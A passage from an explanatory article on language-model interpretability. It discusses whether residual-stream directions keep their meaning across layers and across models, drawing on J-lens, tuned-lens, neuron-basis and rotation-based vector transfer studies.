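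In their commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish the J-space from a possible space of concepts that aren't tied to tokens. That space might have one representation for "dog" where the vocabulary has "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", another for "sheepdog", and separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-space might approximate only part of it. They also warn that the J-lens selects directions that influence later text, which makes it less surprising that those directions have unusually wide effects inside the model.

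The paper gives some evidence that the approximation is imperfect. In the early part of the band, MLP blocks respond even more strongly to some SAE features than to the J-lens vectors, which suggests that those features are closer to the directions the model uses. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear in the readout without showing that the spider has eight legs.

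It is also unclear whether the early layers still lack concepts that the model could put into words, or hold them in a form that the lens can't read. J_l replaces everything between layer l and the output with one fixed matrix, which for an early layer is nearly the whole network. A blank readout at layer 20 is therefore poor evidence that the model has no abstract content there.

A commenter on LessWrong asks whether the J-lens would have found non-verbal content if there were any. It would probably miss most of it, and what it finds depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's group found that these tokens appear in the readout after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of poetry. Pushing the vectors away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. The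 result is preliminary, and some of the effect might come from disrupting the model generally. An English model could have the same internal state but no single token for it, so the J-lens would have no word to show.

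## Do all layers, and different models, use the same coordinates?

If layer 5 adds a "verb" label to the stream, layer 30 can use it only if the same direction still means "verb" there. Addition carries the label forward, but each layer has its own matrices, and training could give the direction a different use in later layers. The label view requires the same code in every layer, while the abstract-space view allows the middle layers to use a different one.

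Two separately trained models might arrange their concepts in the same way, even though there is no reason to expect entry 412 of the stream to mean the same thing in both. If they do, a change of coordinates would turn one model's vectors into the other's.

### A separate map for each layer

The logit lens fails in the middle layers of some models, so Nora Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens (2023). It first applies a learned map to the vector, with a separate map for each layer trained to match the model's final prediction. (The adjusted lens that Lombardo and colleagues used is of this kind.)

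The need for a separate map at each layer is weaker evidence than it seems that coordinates drift with depth, because the map also makes up for computation the model hasn't done yet. In the earlier example of the capital of Poland, GPT-2's top prediction changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at layer 20. Even if each word had the same direction at every layer, a lens for layer 18 might predict better by turning part of "Poland" into "Warsaw", while a lens for layer 22 would gain nothing from this. The two maps would then differ even though the coordinates were the same. Nanda suggests that the tuned lens skips ahead to later conclusions, which would mean that real maps do something like this.

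The direction for grammatical number that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia is a better example of drift. It turned with depth as MLP blocks added to it. But if the blocks only add to the old direction, a later layer can still read part of the information along that direction.

Sparse autoencoder features that are active at only some layers would be harder to interpret. A feature active at layer 10 but not at layer 25 may have moved to a new direction, or the layers in between may have deleted it. It may also be unchanged but now too small a part of the vector to pass the autoencoder's threshold.

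### Labels that fade without moving

A label can become a smaller part of the vector just because the vector grows. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the vector's length in a range of models. In the largest GPT-2, it grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, to almost five times its starting length. In most of the models, the length grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, though in some the vectors shrank. Aubry and colleagues later found in 38 models that the size of the change each layer makes to the vector also grows roughly exponentially with depth.

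Over 40 layers, growth of 5% per layer gives

1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7.04

Suppose an early layer adds a label of length 1 to a stream of length 5, and 40 layers later the stream has grown to length 35. The label has gone from 20% of the stream's length to less than 3%. Each block's input is a normalized copy of the stream, so a neuron with the same weights would respond to the label only a seventh as strongly in the later layer.

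If every label had a direction to itself, later layers could largely compensate for the stream's growth by using larger weights. In a crowded stream, however, the rest of the vector also contributes along the label's direction. With 4,096 entries, an unrelated vector typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. When the label has length 1 and the rest of the stream has length 5, the rest contributes about 5/64, or 0.08, along the label's direction. Forty layers later, the rest has grown to length 35 and contributes about 35/64, or 0.55. The label's direction stays the same, but its size falls from about 13 times the background to less than twice the background.

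Heimersheim and Turner think this growth may substitute for deleting old features. Because a block receives only the normalized stream, it can't easily compute the exact vector that would cancel an old feature, but it can overshadow that feature by writing new ones 4.5% larger. When they fed random vectors of a standard size into GPT-2's MLP blocks, the outputs grew at about the same rate in layers 30 to 43, so at least part of the growth is built into the weights. This result doesn't show what the growth is for, and they say they haven't fully understood the mechanics.

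A model can also keep a label strong by adding it again. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly strengthen what is already in the residual stream. The growth of the vectors therefore makes the original token embedding less likely to stay prominent, but it doesn't show that any direction changes meaning.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

The tuned lens works on whole vectors. A more direct test takes a single addition to the stream and checks whether it means the same thing at another depth. Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran this test on neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. An MLP block's output is a sum of its neurons' fixed output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, so it resembles the label picture's sum, with the output vectors as labels.

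One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the evangelist John. Its activation is negative in both, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. If the coordinates changed with depth, the same vector would promote something else when added at layer 15, for example. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers.

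This also limits how far the code can slowly drift. If it turned by 2 degrees per layer, neighbouring layers would look almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. But over 30 layers it would turn by 60 degrees, reducing the similarity to 0.5. Moving an output across many layers should reveal a change of that size.

However, some of this constancy follows from the transformer's design. A neuron's output reaches the last layer directly through the residual stream, as well as through its effects on later blocks. A vector that matches the output vector for "John" will therefore promote "John" from almost any layer, even if the blocks in between don't use it. This makes the result better evidence that the vector has a consistent effect at the output step than evidence that layer 30 can use a label from layer 5.

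The neuron result and the tuned lens are compatible because layers can change the content of a token's vector while each direction keeps its meaning. In the example of Poland, later layers replace the country with its capital, so a lens needs a different map before and after that step, even if the directions for "Poland" and "Warsaw" stay fixed. Both results also allow some drift in what the directions mean, since the neurons' outputs keep only roughly the same meaning, and only across most layers.

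A comparison of J-lens vectors suggests where the exceptions might be. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes experiments that an AI model ran almost autonomously on several open models. One of them compares the J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens at every pair of layers in Qwen3 1.7B. If the rows of a matrix V are these vectors after subtracting their average, the table K = VVᵀ records how strongly each pair of tokens points the same way. The similarity of two layers is

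CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (|K_A| |K_B|)

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in K_A and K_B. A CKA (centred kernel alignment) score of 1 means that the two sets of vectors have the same shape, even if one is rotated relative to the other.

The layers fell into a block near the input, a long middle block and a small block near the output. This pattern would fit a code that is stable through most of the network and different at the ends. But CKA ignores rotation, so a high score within a block doesn't show that "France" has the same direction in every layer of that block. Elie also warns that he isn't an expert and that the experimental design might not make sense to an expert, so the blocks are a tentative finding that needs follow-up.

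### Are neurons the labels?

A neuron's output vector would make a good label if the vector keeps its meaning and the neuron responds to one recognizable thing. Most researchers had given up on this idea because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs, and had turned to learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later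 to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. Cammarata regards this as one idea that branched out, but someone else could reasonably count it as several.

A neuron's output may also be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as directions found by training. Neither result shows that a neuron's output corresponds to a category a linguist would recognize.

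The label picture also requires that only a few labels are active at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026) on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the selected blocks and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

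Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or around 4,600 per layer across the largest model's 62 layers. The number also rose with model size in the three other families of non-mixture models.

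Each layer adds a sum of thousands of vectors, which is hard to describe as a word with a few labels attached, even if each vector is readable by itself. But many neurons may contribute to the same label, so there could be far fewer labels than neurons, and counting neurons can't settle whether that description fits.

### What could two models have in common?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Much of the evidence comes from comparing relations within each model, for example whether a concept has the same nearest neighbours in two models.

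We can't compare the vectors entry by entry, because rotating the whole stream changes the numbers without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that individual entries are not quite as arbitrary in practice as this implies. It tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training method that scales the updates to each entry separately. But this doesn't make entries with the same number correspond across models.

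Rotation is nearly the only freedom of this kind. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain why. Suppose we replace every stream vector h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A later block can undo the change if there is a matrix L such that L norm(Mh) = norm(h) for every h. With normalization that divides a vector by its length (up to a constant), this means

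L M h = (|Mh| / |h|) h

The matrix LM therefore only rescales each vector, and a matrix can do this to every vector only if the factor is always the same. So |Mh|/|h| is constant, and M must be a rotation (possibly with a reflection) times a number. A stretch along one direction would change the model's behaviour, so the angles between a model's vectors are not arbitrary, although its coordinates are.

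This argument applies to one model at a time, and two separately trained models could still have different angles between concepts. If the angles and relative lengths are the same in both, a rotation and one change of scale will map one model's concept vectors exactly onto the other's.

In small models, separate training runs of the same design produce coordinates that differ mostly by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained runs of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one run was applied to another, the share of variance explained was between −2.11 and 0.75, where a negative value means that the SAE did worse than always guessing the average vector. After a rotation, the share was between 0.85 and 0.99. A rotation also helped to match an early stage of one run to its final stage, so a model's coordinates can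 rotate during training. The study did not test large models or compare different designs.

### "France" from one model, "Paris" from another

Different models may have similar geometry and still be unable to use each other's vectors. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether they can. The Stanford team formed 20 donor-recipient pairs from 12 models in eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

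For example, a recipient given the prompt "The capital of Germany is" should output "Berlin". The researchers took the donor's vector at "France", converted it to the recipient's coordinates, and substituted it for the recipient's vector at "Germany". If the recipient then output "Paris", the transfer had worked. They used the country's vector instead of the capital's so that the recipient's own later layers still had to retrieve the answer.

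The conversion has the form

ẑ_B = μ_B + s R (z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the average vectors in the two models, R is a rotation, and s is a single number that matches the overall spread of the two models' vectors. The best R has an exact formula, so the researchers didn't have to train a network. They write the donor's and recipient's centred vectors for the same subjects as the columns of Z_A and Z_B. They then compute the singular value decomposition Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ and set R = UVᵀ. If the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the same formula gives the nearest equivalent of a rotation.

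The full set contained 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. Cheng and colleagues fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models got right, and tested it on facts about other subjects.

| Vector inserted into the recipient | Median success | Range over 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own vector for the new subject | 55% | 44% to 65% |
| The donor's vector, rotated and rescaled | 41% | 34% to 46% |
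| Best control, such as a random rotation | At most 2.2% | 0.6% to 2.2% |

The donor's vector therefore worked about three quarters as often as the recipient's own. Even the recipient's own failed almost half the time, perhaps because changing one position at one layer leaves other information about Germany in place.

More flexible maps rarely beat the rotation. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a general linear map, did so in only four of the 20 pairs, even with rescaled results. A small trained network did better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. A chain of rotations through a third model kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. A rotation that used only 256 dimensions per model kept 74%, so most of the transferable information lies in a small part of the stream.

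For some recipients, a rotated vector also recovered 18% of the facts that they store but fail to recall. In those cases the recipient's weights seem to contain the answer, but its own vector for the subject works poorly for retrieving it.

These results are good evidence of a common structure, but shared labels would transfer just as well as a shared abstract space. Suppose two models both represent France as 2 × country + Europe and Japan as 2 × country + Asia, but each model uses its own set of three perpendicular directions for the labels. A rotation that maps one model's label directions onto the other's will also map both countries exactly. A rotation could also map points in a continuous space of meaning exactly, provided the distances between them were the same in both models.

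The experiment does count against a third possibility, that each subject has its own direction unrelated to the others. Fitting a rotation on Germany, Japan and other subjects would give no information about where to map a direction that only France uses. Because the researchers tested subjects that were not used to fit the rotation, the successful transfers must rely largely on directions that many subjects share. Shared directions are consistent with either labels or an abstract space.

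The common structure also may not extend to every layer or every kind of content. For each pair, Cheng and colleagues chose the donor and recipient layers that worked best on a validation set. They tested vectors for subjects in factual questions, not grammatical roles or the state of an argument. The models probably also learned from much of the same internet text, so they could agree because they learned the same associations rather than because they converged on reality.

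### Do words have the same effects in different models?

Researchers can also compare models by their J-lens vectors, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. This comparison tests whether the models can be steered in similar ways, as well as whether they have similar vectors.

Murphy and Brostow did this for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. Between models of different families, the average CKA score rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 near the end. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Most of the agreement is already in the vectors that the output step uses for each word, which score 0.64 by themselves. The intermediate layers add some agreement, but much less than the difference between 0.002 and 0.78. Removing what word co-occurrence and an older set of word vectors could predict left a score of 0.72, so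 simple word statistics don't explain most of the agreement.

They also fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. If adding the vector for "dog" in one model has the side effect of making "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", adding the rotated vector in a second model should have similar side effects. In late layers, the rotated vector's side effects correlated at 0.72 with those of the second model's own vector. The best linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of that correlation.

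Elie's exploratory comparison gives similar but somewhat lower figures, with CKA scores of about 0.5 to 0.7 between different models at the same relative depth. Two separate estimates of the same model's J-lens have a CKA score of about 0.997, so the differences between models are much too large to be estimation error.

Some of that gap may still not reflect any difference in how the models process text. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that part of the Jacobian can differ between two models that behave identically on ordinary inputs. Suppose a stream has two entries, x and y, and y is always 0 in real text. If one model outputs x and the other outputs x + 100y, they give the same answers on real text, but their Jacobians are (1, 0) and (1, 100). The J-lens would make them look very different because it includes the y direction, which neither model normally uses.

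In one check, Murphy and Brostow gave more weight to the directions along which a model's vectors normally vary, and the late-layer score rose from 0.78 to 0.91. So two models may agree more in ordinary use than their plain J-lens vectors suggest.

The agreement partly extends to image models that were never trained on text. Murphy and Brostow used 19 models that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Adding a language model's rotated vector for a category made that category about 20 times as likely relative to the others, but on a logarithmic scale this was only 23% of the effect of the image model's own vector. Closely related categories also got about two thirds of the increase, so the rotated vector often indicated the general type of object better than the exact category.

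The J-lens vectors of image models trained without named categories did not agree with those of language models, though their ordinary vectors did. This suggests that the agreement depends partly on the training task. People chose the 1,000 named categories, so an image model that learns to tell a violin from a cello is learning some of the distinctions people make with words.
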